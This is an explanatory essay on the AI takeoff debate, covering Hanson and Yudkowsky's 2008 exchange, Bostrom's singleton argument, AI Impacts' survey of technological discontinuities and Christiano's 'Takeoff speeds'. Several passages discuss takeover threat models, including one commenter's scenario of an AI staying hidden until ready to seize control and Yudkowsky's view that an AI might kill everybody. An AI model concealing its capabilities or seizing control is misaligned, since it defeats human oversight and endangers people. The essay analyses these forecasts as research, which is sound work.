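# How the 2018 arguments for gradual AI takeoff came to imply many actors and early warning

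## What people disagreed about before 2018

AI "takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Most accounts place it around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine clever enough to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". People who think about AI have disagreed ever since about whether anything like that would happen and what it would look like from outside.

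In February 2018, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano each argued that powerful AI would probably arrive without a sudden jump. AI Impacts made its case on a web page, and Christiano made his in the essay "Takeoff speeds". Readers came to attach three further claims to these arguments: that many labs would be near the frontier, that weaker AI would be in wide use first, and that failures would appear in time for people to respond. Judging whether those claims follow requires separating several questions that people had been answering together for at least a decade.

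### Five questions

Someone who calls takeoff "fast" or "slow" may have any of these in mind:

1. How long does AI take to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it?
2. Does any single advance land far above the past trend? Such an advance is a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress that it equals.
3. When AI becomes extremely powerful, does one actor have it, or do several?
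4. Have weaker systems already spread through the economy by then?
5. Do weaker systems go wrong in visible ways, early enough for people to do something about it?

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, points out that writers often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably. But fast progress can be smooth. If the weed on a pond doubles its area every day and covers the whole surface on day 30, an owner who visits once a week finds about 0.2% of the pond covered on day 21, a quarter on day 28, and all of it on day 35. The growth is continuous, but it gives the owner very little useful notice.

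Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point about AI by imagining an intelligence score that triples every year. When the score goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Both years follow the same steady trend, and someone who later found the right thing to measure would see no jump.

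In a unipolar outcome, a single actor holds the decisive power, and in a multipolar outcome, several do. An actor may be a company, a state or an AI system. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, a lead in technology and other areas large enough for one party to take control of the world. He calls a party that does so and faces no rival a singleton. The term is neutral about whether the result is good, and in *What is a Singleton?* Bostrom gives a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine as possible examples.

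It is hard to say, even in hindsight, who has ever had a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader proposed the Spanish in sixteenth-century America, where a few hundred men brought down two empires. Others answered that local allies and imported diseases were responsible for much of the conquest. The same reader suggested the United States in the first year of the atom bomb. Another doubted it because the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace added that even if the United States as a whole could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have struggled to.

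### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought that a single project could build an AI able to rewrite its own methods of thinking, so that each improvement helped it find the next. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he argued that this loop should either peter out or "go FOOM", the participants' word for explosive self-improvement, because it would grow at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate. Hanson expected growth to come from a whole economy, in which many teams sell, copy and build on one another's thousands of small innovations. Farming and industry had each sped up growth enormously without leaving one party with everything. Hanson put the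 chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

Hanson and Yudkowsky tested their views on the case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team first showed the computer mouse to the public in 1968. Engelbart wanted his group to build tools that would help it build better tools, and he understood earlier than almost anyone what those tools would look like. Hanson asked why the team had not pulled ahead of the rest of the world, and answered that useful tools need a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had not improved the team's work enough. If tools account for 5% of a team's performance, making them 50% better makes the team 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If they account for half, the gain is 25%. Engelbart's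 tools made it easier to copy and paste a sentence, but they did not improve the brain of the person writing it. The main disagreement was therefore about how much of the work of making AI an AI could take over from the people and firms around it.

Hanson's estimate of under 1% illustrates how the five questions got combined. It concerns a *single* AI that changes *suddenly* and *without warning* from being *nearly powerless*, and so presumably of little use to anybody. Someone could agree with him that this combination was unlikely and still expect any one part of it. The posts and the comments under them give reasons to consider the parts separately.

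On the number of actors, Hanson asked readers to imagine firms competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone, and listed what determines how far the best product outclasses the rest. The gap grows when earlier wins make later wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks when firms depend on one another for parts, share standards, or leak information that rivals can copy. Hanson attributed the smaller gaps in farming and industry mainly to leakier information. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. Recursivity is the only item on either list that is close to the pace of AI progress, and it concerns one competitor's internal loop rather than the pace of the whole field. Yudkowsky's later work also treated the number of actors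 as a separate question. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which announced a paper he published in 2013, lists as its own topic whether to expect a "local" explosion inside one project or a "global" one across the economy.

Whether people would be using weaker AI beforehand depended partly on whether a lab chose to sell its improvements or keep them secret, since it could make the same technical progress either way. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which sells a few minor patents, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. In his favored scenario, in which the first human-level machines are software emulations of scanned human brains, the leading project is probably not much more than a year ahead. It starts selling its product because the revenue is irresistible, and regulators and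 customers then take months or years to adjust to it.

One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* took the term to mean an explosion without warning, but noted that people might get years or decades of notice if the explosion had to wait for an AI able to rewrite an AI textbook. Another thought people would be unable to react even to a takeoff lasting six months, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it was ready to seize control. If both were right, an explosion over a weekend could come after decades of warning, while one lasting six months could come without any.

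### Bostrom's categories

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. He asked how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one, and gave three answers: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. His reasoning rests on a simple equation:

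Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply at the "crossover", after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. He thought recalcitrance might fall as well, for instance if one last insight completed an otherwise finished design, or if a project could buy far more hardware.

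He then compared the length of takeoff with the gap between competitors, which he expected to resemble the years or decades that separated countries in building nuclear weapons and rockets. A project that completed a fast takeoff would finish before its nearest rival began. Unless the projects had joined forces beforehand, the leader would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage and become a singleton.

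Christiano, who wrote the gradualist essay in 2018, had accepted much of this. In a 2014 comment in the reading group, he agreed that very fast change would tend to give one party a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised the world. If change was slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant had discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even this would leave the team with a modest share of total output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

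Bostrom's link between a fast takeoff and a single winner does not imply that a slower takeoff produces many actors. If takeoff takes days, a rival a year behind cannot catch up. If it takes three years, the outcome depends on the size of the lead: a project four years ahead still finishes before its rivals begin, while one two months ahead has competitors throughout. So rejecting a fast takeoff removes one reason to expect a single winner, but concluding that there will be many actors also requires a premise about lead times.

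Hanson, reviewing the book on his blog Overcoming Bias, objected mainly to the idea that a single project would overtake the world, and said little against rapid growth itself. He granted that smarter machines might greatly raise the growth rate of the whole economy, and unevenly. But he could not see how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could within weeks become better at innovation than everyone else combined, when a broadly capable system probably needs thousands of good software modules. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging one and waving it about in the city square. The objection is strong against a small project working in isolation, but much weaker against one that already commands a large share of the world's computing power and talent, a case Hanson was not addressing.

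### What the gradualists lacked

By the start of 2018, the gradualists had a plausible picture of growth and a list of objections to the alternative, but no definition of "gradual" that anyone could check against data. Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between two levels of machine ability, for which no agreed test existed. The broader definition of takeoff measured the time from small influence to overwhelming influence, and Hanson thought in terms of economic growth rates. Astral Codex Ten describes the process Yudkowsky had in mind as lasting anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where the measurement begins. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, called the criteria for takeoff "generally ambiguous". In his essay, Christiano would propose a test based on world output, which counts a takeoff as slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles over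 one, although Bostrom might well have called such a takeoff moderate.

They also lacked a base rate, a count of how often technologies of any kind had jumped far ahead of their trend. Hanson had three cases of a sudden, lasting rise in the growth rate: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. In *Foom Debate, Again*, on Overcoming Bias, he called them only a "useful if weak" starting point. Yudkowsky objected that anyone can choose a favorite comparison and refuse to give it up, a habit he called "reference class tennis". He preferred comparisons with the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence. With so few cases, the conclusion depends almost entirely on which ones are included.

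The reading group's discussion of Bostrom's argument had the same gap. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace (2014) laid out the argument in ten steps and said that she did not think it held. In the comments, one participant wrote that a single late insight could conceivably complete an otherwise finished design, as Bostrom had suggested, but that this "seems to rarely happen at a large scale". The participant did not say how rarely, or in what sort of technology. Finding out would have required going through the history of many technologies and measuring the jumps, which AI Impacts had set out to do.

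## The AI Impacts survey of technological jumps, as it stood in February 2018

AI Impacts published its first list of technological jumps, *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress*, on 31 December 2014 and opened a fuller investigation in February 2015. In between, Katja Grace, who had written the posts for the reading group on Bostrom's book, explained the project on the AI Impacts blog.

### Why AI Impacts went looking for jumps

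In *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, Grace (2015) wanted to settle this question early because the answer determines which other evidence is worth collecting. Forecasters who expect AI to improve steadily can estimate when it will reach human level from its current rate of progress and the distance left, or track how quickly machines replace workers, but these methods are much less informative for those who expect one abrupt leap. Grace also listed reasons people gave for expecting a leap: one insight can transform a piece of software, new algorithms can be used without building factories, the ingredients of intelligence may be simple, and an AI that writes software might speed up its own development.

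Grace's main case was explosives. A weight of explosive that would have blown up one tree stump in the year 800 could have blown up a little more than three in the 1930s. A decade later, the same weight of the first nuclear weapons could have blown up about nine thousand. Explosive power per unit of weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, and then it doubled more than eleven times at once. At 550 years per doubling, eleven doublings come to about 6,000 years of progress. Her next best case was superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. In 1986, the discovery of a new class of materials raised the highest temperature at which any known material could do this by about 150 years' worth of progress.

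In August 2015 AI Impacts (2015) offered $50 to $500 for each further good example of a sudden jump, and preferred those that packed more than 20 years of normal progress into less than one year and that concerned a broad category of technology. According to *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, Hsu's report for Discover magazine, AI Impacts counted a jump of more than 10 years as moderate and one of more than 100 years as large. The offer closed in November 2016. The announcement, last revised in September 2017, still listed only two good examples, nuclear weapons and superconductors, and one unnamed moderate example. AI Impacts also had a large backlog of unchecked entries.

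### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts first published a written account of its method in June 2019, more than a year after the February 2018 page. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the practice of December 2019 and notes that methods had varied since 2015. But the main idea, counting a jump in years of past progress, goes back to the beginning. The work on each case has four steps:

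1. Pick a suspected case. AI Impacts asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, took entries for the bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes in them.
2. Choose a metric, a number that tracks how good the technology is. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, the metric might be the pounds of cotton that one person can clean in a day, or the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton. In practice the choice depends heavily on which historical data exist.
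3. Fit the past rate of progress. A researcher looks at the earlier records, decides whether they follow a straight line or grow by a steady percentage, chooses the year in which the current trend began, and takes the average rate since then.
4. Convert the new record into years. The researcher works out how long the old trend would have taken to make the same gain, and subtracts the time that really passed.

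AI Impacts illustrates the calculation with a made-up technology. It stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but it took five:

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95

The development is therefore a 95-year discontinuity, just below the threshold for a large one. The subtraction matters most when a field has been idle. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes all the progress expected for that century at once, its discontinuity is zero, even if the jump startled people at the time.

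The third step leaves the most to judgment. Grace measured explosives in doublings, and noted that a straight-line trend would give a far more extreme answer. A gain of two or three tree stumps in 1,100 years, extended in a straight line, would take a few million years to reach nine thousand. In ambiguous cases, AI Impacts tends to assume steady percentage growth, which usually makes a jump look smaller. One jump does not change the expected rate, but after two in a row the researcher starts a new trend. This is a sensible way to find single advances that break a pattern, but if AI progress sped up enormously and stayed fast, the method would record one or two discontinuities and then treat the new speed as normal.

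Finally, AI Impacts looked for jumps where it already suspected them. The later text of its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) treats the resulting frequency as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. This selection biases the sample against the gradualist conclusion, so a low count would be fairly good evidence that jumps are rare.

### The evidence on 23 February 2018

AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* on 23 February 2018, three years into the survey, and kept editing the page until at least May 2020. Its two online copies now have different opening sentences, and neither can be firmly dated to February 2018. In one, AI Impacts says it is not convinced by any argument it has seen for a large jump in AI, and in the other that it does not know of any "seemingly compelling" ones. In both copies, AI Impacts calls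 the base rate for all technologies "extremely low" and treats the question as open.

On 24 February, in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) introduced the page as an attempt to write down arguments that often existed only in personal conversations, because she thought the debate had changed few minds. She did not yet find any of the arguments she had collected very compelling. But she wrote that she was "probably missing things", since many people who had thought about the matter gave a substantial probability to a takeoff inside one project.

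In its passage on the historical evidence, AI Impacts judges that jumps of more than about ten years' progress in a single advance are rare. It says that it has verified around five, knows of several other likely cases, and has not finished the work. (The finished list of April 2020 has 63 events, many of them small or doubtful.) A footnote names four documented jumps of more than ten years: nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and "somewhat faster aeroplanes". The page illustrates a discontinuity with computer chess, where the best program's rating in 2007 was a bit over five years ahead of its trend, too small to count as one of the ten-year jumps.

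The claim that jumps are rare covers only natural and desirable metrics, meaning numbers that somebody would reasonably want to improve. AI Impacts expects plenty of jumps in metrics that are very narrow or that nobody is trying to improve. For example, the number of people using one version of an operating system jumps on its release day, but the number using any operating system does not. The claim also excludes the moment when a metric first rises above zero. The first Xootr scooter raised the number of Xootr scooters from zero to one, which by this measure is infinitely many years of progress.

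The February 2018 page lists about five verified jumps but doesn't give the number of trends examined, which is needed to calculate a base rate. Three years of searching, with a cash reward for part of that time, had confirmed few jumps, which is some evidence that they are uncommon. But many suggested cases had not been checked, so the list could have been short even if jumps were common. The evidence available that month supports "rare" reasonably well, but "extremely low" was a judgment by people who had looked at many more cases than they had finished checking.

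### Eleven reasons AI might be different

AI Impacts first asked how likely a jump is for a technology we know nothing specific about, and judged it quite unlikely. It then asked whether AGI has some special feature that makes a jump near its arrival much more likely than usual. The page lists eleven possible features, each with counterarguments and, in most cases, the findings that would make AI Impacts take the argument more seriously.

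Under this structure, anyone who expects a jump has to do more than describe a way AI might leap ahead. If other technologies share the feature that is supposed to cause the jump, and they rarely jump, then the feature does not usually cause jumps. AI Impacts uses this reply, or something close to it, against about half of the eleven arguments. The reply is good if the historical count is reliable and the feature is about as strong in AI as elsewhere.

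#### Human evolution

Humans are far more successful than other members of the hominid family, which includes the great apes, despite being closely related to them. According to the hominid variation argument, this suggests that evolution hit a sudden rise in the returns to intelligence near the human level, and that AI research may hit it too.

AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for the things humans are good at, such as science and industry. By that standard, humans may not be so far ahead of earlier hominids. AI developers, by contrast, want systems that can do human work. AI Impacts argues that if somebody had bred apes for human-like success from the start, they would probably have produced human-like but somewhat worse agents with chimpanzee-sized brains along the way. It also doubts that individual brainpower explains human success.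 Language and other ways of sharing ideas may have made groups clever without making each member much cleverer.

The closely related brain scaling argument is that if a larger brain is what separates people from apes, more computing hardware might bring disproportionate gains to AI. AI Impacts replies that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level. It names three questions whose answers could make either argument compelling: whether individual humans are radically better than apes at particular mental tasks that evolution might have been selecting for, how much of humanity's success comes from individual ability, and how closely brain size tracks intelligence or important skills.

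#### Intelligence explosion

This is the feedback loop that Good and Yudkowsky described. AI Impacts notes that the loop might start when AI reaches human level at a few tasks, such as AI development, well before anybody recognizes AI as human-level in general.

AI Impacts replied that positive feedback loops are common and that very few run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate what happens in the world. It wanted either a strong reason to expect this loop to be unusually fast and persistent, or quantitative models, based on current relationships between the relevant quantities, that predicted very rapid growth. It knew of no such argument in 2018, though it thought contenders probably existed.

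AI Impacts also concedes that an intelligence explosion "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the last. It includes the argument because the result might feel like a jump to the people living through it. But the survey covers single advances far above a trend, so their rarity in the history of ships and explosives is little evidence about whether a feedback loop will accelerate smoothly to an extreme speed. Better evidence would be a list of past feedback loops and how far each one ran, which AI Impacts did not have. Its reply to the best-known argument for a fast takeoff therefore rests on a general impression that most loops die out, not on the survey.

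#### One algorithm

A simple technology may take only a few steps to discover, perhaps one, and if it is valuable, each step could bring a lot of progress. Some people suspect that intelligence is simple in this way. Evolution found it fairly quickly, and the kinds of thinking needed to play the board game Go might be nearly all that a wide range of intellectual work requires. If researchers have not yet found the algorithm for intelligence, discovering it could cause a jump. If they already have it, perhaps in deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, then the remaining work is mostly gathering enough hardware, which would normally bring steady progress.

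AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. If no earlier invention was simple in the relevant sense, it argues, we need a strong reason to believe that intelligence will be the first. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple for an innovation, and if very simple innovations turned out to cause jumps that the survey had missed. The survey could easily have missed such a pattern, because AI Impacts had checked only a fraction of its suggested cases.

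A related argument concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had recently taught itself several board games with a single method. Some people regarded it as a jump in the ability of one system to play many games. AI Impacts had not looked into this, and was unsure whether anybody had previously worked hard on that ability. One jump among many areas of AI would not raise its expectations much anyway, but it would think further jumps near AGI more likely if recent AI had made at least one substantial leap in something people had been trying to improve. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent study by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, reports that AI Impacts at some point put Go programs on a list of research projects as a particularly important case to check. In February 2018 AI Impacts had not examined AI's own record especially closely, so the page's conclusion about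 AI rests almost entirely on other technologies and on theory.

#### Deployment scaling

Developing the first AGI may take enormous effort, but copying it takes very little. Soon after the first one exists, there could be a huge number of copies, and the world's total intelligence might jump.

AI Impacts thinks that this argument rests on a confusion. Nearly every product is expensive to design and cheap to copy, especially software. When a company releases a better audio player, it can put the program on millions of machines, but each copy replaces a slightly worse player, and users who already have a decent one are slow to switch. The number of copies grows quickly while the quality of music playback around the world hardly changes. If somebody had produced human-level AI software in 2018, it would have been so much better than existing programs that it might have spread very fast, but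 the invention itself would already have been a jump. Cheap copying can make an existing jump bigger, but AI Impacts does not see how it could start one.

The reply depends on the slightly worse predecessor already being in use. If a lab kept its earlier versions to itself, like Hanson's imagined UberTool, its customers could go from a poor product to an excellent one at once. AI Impacts says only that a slightly worse item with many copies "usually" exists. That is true of audio players, but it is a further assumption about AGI.

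The train versus test argument is that searching for a good AI design probably takes far more computing power than training one, and training takes far more than running the finished system. A project with enough hardware for the search could therefore run a vast number of copies as soon as it succeeded. AI Impacts answered that the copies would again replace software that was only somewhat worse, but thought it more likely here that it had misunderstood a stronger form of the argument.

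#### Starting high

The survey excludes each metric's first step above zero, but AGI might be dangerous at that step. A new technology can start high on an unimportant metric. The first aeroplane could not fly far or fast, but it was already 40 feet wide, and flying machines had not grown gradually to that width from near zero. Perhaps AGI could start high on an important metric. It belongs to an especially novel class of things, so it may open up metrics on which nobody has made any progress before. A fully developed AGI would have an enormous effect, and the first crude version might too. Some people also think that AGI does not come in useful low-quality versions.

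According to AI Impacts, a new metric that matters will generally be part of an older and broader one. If AGI arrived with an entirely new trait that could transform the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit would suddenly change, and people have long measured and improved that ability. If no such broad measure jumped, the new trait could not have mattered much. Humans are also evidence that working but imperfect general intelligence is possible.

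The reply moves the argument back to metrics that the survey covers, so the low base rate applies again. This works if the broad metrics are the right ones and have been measured properly, and AI Impacts admitted that it might have systematically missed broad effects of unusual technologies. AI Impacts would change its mind if somebody found a technology that started high on an important metric without moving a broader one, if history showed that ultimately valuable technologies tend to start high or cause jumps, or if new arguments appeared for expecting this of AGI in particular. It knew of no general trend for important technologies to start with bigger jumps, but it had not searched for one. Of the four jumps named in its footnote, it thought only nuclear weapons were arguably "very important".

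The uneven skills argument also concerns the first version of a technology. A machine that replaces a person must be good enough at every part of the job, so by then it will be far better than a person at some parts. The first self-driving cars safe enough for general use might be superb at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might suddenly improve when they arrive. AI Impacts replies that one kind of system often replaces another without causing a large jump. People can also use a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But some strengths can't be used this way, since a computer that reacts very fast but drives unsafely doesn't help a human driver.

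### Payoff thresholds and the price of a gun

Several of these replies depend on the assumption that progress in things people care about is smoother than progress in technical details. The payoff threshold argument is a reason to doubt this. Boats may improve gradually for centuries until one small improvement lets a crew reach the next island. Likewise, steady progress in AI could suddenly change its economic value or its ability to take over the world.

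AI Impacts replies that there is a stronger theoretical reason to expect smoothness in economic value than in technical performance. If people foresee that a particular advance will bring an outsized gain, they will put more effort into it, until the cost of that effort offsets much of the gain. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel slightly faster than 500 meters per second, but extra speed is otherwise only slightly useful. Current guns fire at 100 meters per second. Because buyers would pay a hundred times as much for a gun above the threshold, manufacturers will build one even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much to make. The speed of the best gun then jumps fivefold, but the manufacturer earns little more than before, and the buyer gets a far better gun at a far higher price.

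The result is different if the cost falls suddenly. Suppose an ordinary gun costs $100 to make and is worth $100 to its buyer, so that the fast gun is worth $10,000. If the fast gun costs $9,900, a dollar of manufacturing buys about as much usefulness as before. If it costs $200, a dollar buys fifty times as much. AI Impacts would presumably reply that the $200 gun could not come as a surprise, because somebody would have made the fast gun as soon as its cost fell to $10,000, and its value for money would have improved gradually from there. That is right if the cost falls in small steps. But if a single insight cuts it from $50,000 to $200, nobody makes the gun beforehand and its value for money jumps. The reply therefore depends on the cost of crossing the threshold falling gradually, and whether AI research proceeds that way is a large part of the original dispute.

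It also requires people to see the threshold coming, since nobody invests in reaching 500 meters per second before suspecting that something special happens at that speed. And it requires a market in which the price reflects the gain. That describes firms selling useful software reasonably well, but it fits the boat and the island less well, and "ability to take over the world" hardly at all. An expensive fast gun is still a threat to a country whose enemy has one.

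AI Impacts calls its reply theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it. Its one supporting case is nuclear weapons, which jumped in explosive power per unit of weight but not obviously in explosive power per dollar. The case also shows how little price can matter, because the important change in 1945 was that one bomb could destroy a city, and the price of the explosion was a minor consideration.

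Even if jumps in value turned out to be common, AI Impacts would consider the argument only mildly stronger, because it gives no reason to expect AGI in particular to cross such a threshold. The human-competition argument, the last of the eleven, is meant to supply one. In a world that runs on human labor, a machine that goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better could gain an enormous amount of value at once, and technologies rarely overtake anything as widespread and important as people. AI Impacts replies that there is no single human level to cross, because people differ widely in skill and a machine will overtake the same person at different tasks at different times. It would reconsider if human ability turned out to vary very little in some kind of thinking that matters everywhere.

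## Christiano's case that world output would double gradually before it doubled rapidly

AI Impacts had asked whether AI would jump far ahead of its trend on any metric that people care about. Paul Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" on 24 February 2018, the day after the AI Impacts page. He based his prediction on one metric, world output, which is the total value of the goods and services produced worldwide in a year. He expected very powerful AI to make output grow much faster, and he thought that growth was a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military ones.

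### The criterion

Christiano predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also predicted an 8-year doubling before a 2-year doubling, and so on. Takeoff is slow in his sense if the prediction comes true, and fast if output doubles within a year without first having doubled within four.

The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. If the intervals could overlap, the prediction would be nearly trivial, because output that doubles during 2040 has almost certainly also doubled over the four years ending with 2040. At least one early reader initially thought the intervals could overlap.

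Output that doubles in n years grows by an average of 2^(1/n) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

| Time for output to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano therefore expected growth to average at least 19% a year for four years before the first year of 100% growth. He thought AI that could produce growth of, say, 50% a year would come before AI that could produce 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades.

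Even a slow takeoff in this sense can be fast by ordinary standards. Suppose the growth rate doubles every year, from about 3% to 6%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and finally 100%. In five years, the world goes from ordinary growth to doubling its output in a single year. But output grows about 2.2-fold in the four years before the last one, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the growth rate triples every year instead, output grows by less than 60% in the four years before the first 100% year, and the takeoff counts as fast. The dividing line is a growth rate that slightly more than doubles each year.

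*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result with a different calculation. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. If human output is one unit, total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one unit to three, raising the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI was producing 1/81 of a unit, so total output also roughly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output more than makes up the small shortfall. If AI output grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI was producing only an eighth as much as people, and the economy would have looked almost normal until then.

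Tom Davidson, who later modeled the kind of takeoff that people had been calling "slow", thought the word was a misnomer. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

### Larger effects, sooner

Christiano thought that he mostly agreed with people who expected a fast takeoff about what would happen once superintelligent AI existed, but disagreed with them about the time before that. In the fast scenario, as he described it, weaker systems may matter somewhat but are minor compared with the "real" AGI, and growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In his own scenario, weaker systems have already changed the world radically by the time the strongest ones arrive, which is why he said that a slow takeoff means AI has a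 larger impact sooner. He pictured people dealing with AGI in a world where everything was already going crazy, while others pictured a world close to that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a section-by-section response to the essay in a chat, then argued with Christiano there for about two hours. He objected to the word "sooner", because people who expect a fast takeoff often also expect superintelligence to come earlier. For example, one person might expect superintelligence in 2035 to emerge from a nearly normal economy, and another might expect growth of 19% a year in the 2040s and superintelligence in 2050. The second person expects a slow takeoff, but expects every large effect of AI to come later than the first person does. Christiano's claim holds if both scenarios reach superintelligence on the same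 date, but it implies nothing about how many years are left.

Yudkowsky also rejected the scenario of 3,000% growth. He expected growth to stay at about 5% until an AI killed everybody within seconds. He was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI converting the solar system into something else counts as a one-year doubling.

### Two premises

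Christiano's basic argument has two steps:

1. Before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would also transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

If both are true, the world has already changed radically by the time the incredibly intelligent AI arrives. Christiano thought this way of reasoning had a great track record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also agreed with a reader who explained the argument in terms of trade-offs. Developers want AI to be as useful as possible, but they have to give up some of one quality, such as speed, to get more of another, such as breadth. The best combinations available at any time probably improve gradually, so a system that beats the existing ones in every quality is unlikely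 to appear suddenly.

The AI Impacts survey had found few large jumps in the performance of technologies, which supports the first premise better than the second. Nobody had made a comparable count of how often a slightly worse version of something has almost the same effect on the world.

The premises also imply that a slightly worse AI would come before the best one, but not how long before. A four-year doubling could fit into a gap of five years but not five days. So Christiano's argument required that the step from "slightly worse" to "incredibly intelligent" take years, and that firms use the weaker systems in the meantime. Yudkowsky doubted both, and thought, among other things, that regulation would keep useful AI out of much of the economy.

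Most of the essay discusses reasons AI might be an exception to the usual pattern, as nuclear weapons were. Christiano said he would be pretty persuaded if any of these reasons were anywhere near as strong as the reasons to expect nuclear weapons to cause a jump.

### Chimps and humans

Christiano considered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument against his view. Chimpanzee brains are only about a third the size of human brains, but chimpanzees are far worse at science, technology and passing on culture. If evolution had been selecting for engineering ability, this would suggest that tripling an AI's computing power and making small adjustments could make it enormously more powerful.

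Christiano replied, as AI Impacts did, that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to design tools or accumulate knowledge, so there may be simple changes it never made that would make chimpanzees much better at either. A process can improve gradually at what it optimizes while changing very abruptly in other ways. AI developers will optimize directly for usefulness, so Christiano expected usefulness to improve smoothly. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the reply with a company that forgot to set up a sales department. The company designs better and better products but sells almost none until the chief executive notices, and sales then rise from near zero to millions of units overnight. A company that had cared about profit all along would not have such a jump available.

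Christiano added that "the prior probability of the story I've told upper bounds the possible update". Suppose that, if intelligence were much like other technologies, evolution would have had a one-in-three chance of producing the sudden rise of humans as a side effect. If intelligence instead tends to jump, the probability of that rise was at most one, so the evidence can multiply the odds in favor of jumps by at most three. How much this protects Christiano's argument depends on how plausible the side-effect story was to begin with, and Yudkowsky thought that stories made to explain away the few contrary data points often start out with low probability.

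Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the same history. Chimpanzees can't build a nuclear plant because that requires mastering many fields their ancestors never faced. Humans can, although evolution shaped their brains for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other humans. They gained the ability to master all those fields through changes to relatively few genes. He concluded that some small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it far more general, and that AI researchers might come across something similar. He granted that progress could follow a different curve when people optimize for generality than it did under evolution. But he saw no reason to assume that the curve would include an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years and too limited to build a better AI in that time.

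Both of them were partly right on this point. The evolutionary record is weak evidence about how fast usefulness rises when somebody is aiming for it, because nobody was aiming for it during evolution. It is better evidence that very general minds can be similar in design to much less general ones. Astral Codex Ten concluded that Christiano had shown the comparison deserved little weight, but also worked out what it would imply if taken literally. The seven million years since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees are about the same fraction of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most major groups of animals appeared, as one year is of the history of AI research. Chimpanzee-level AI would then come about a year before human-level AI, which is too little time for a four-year doubling of world output.

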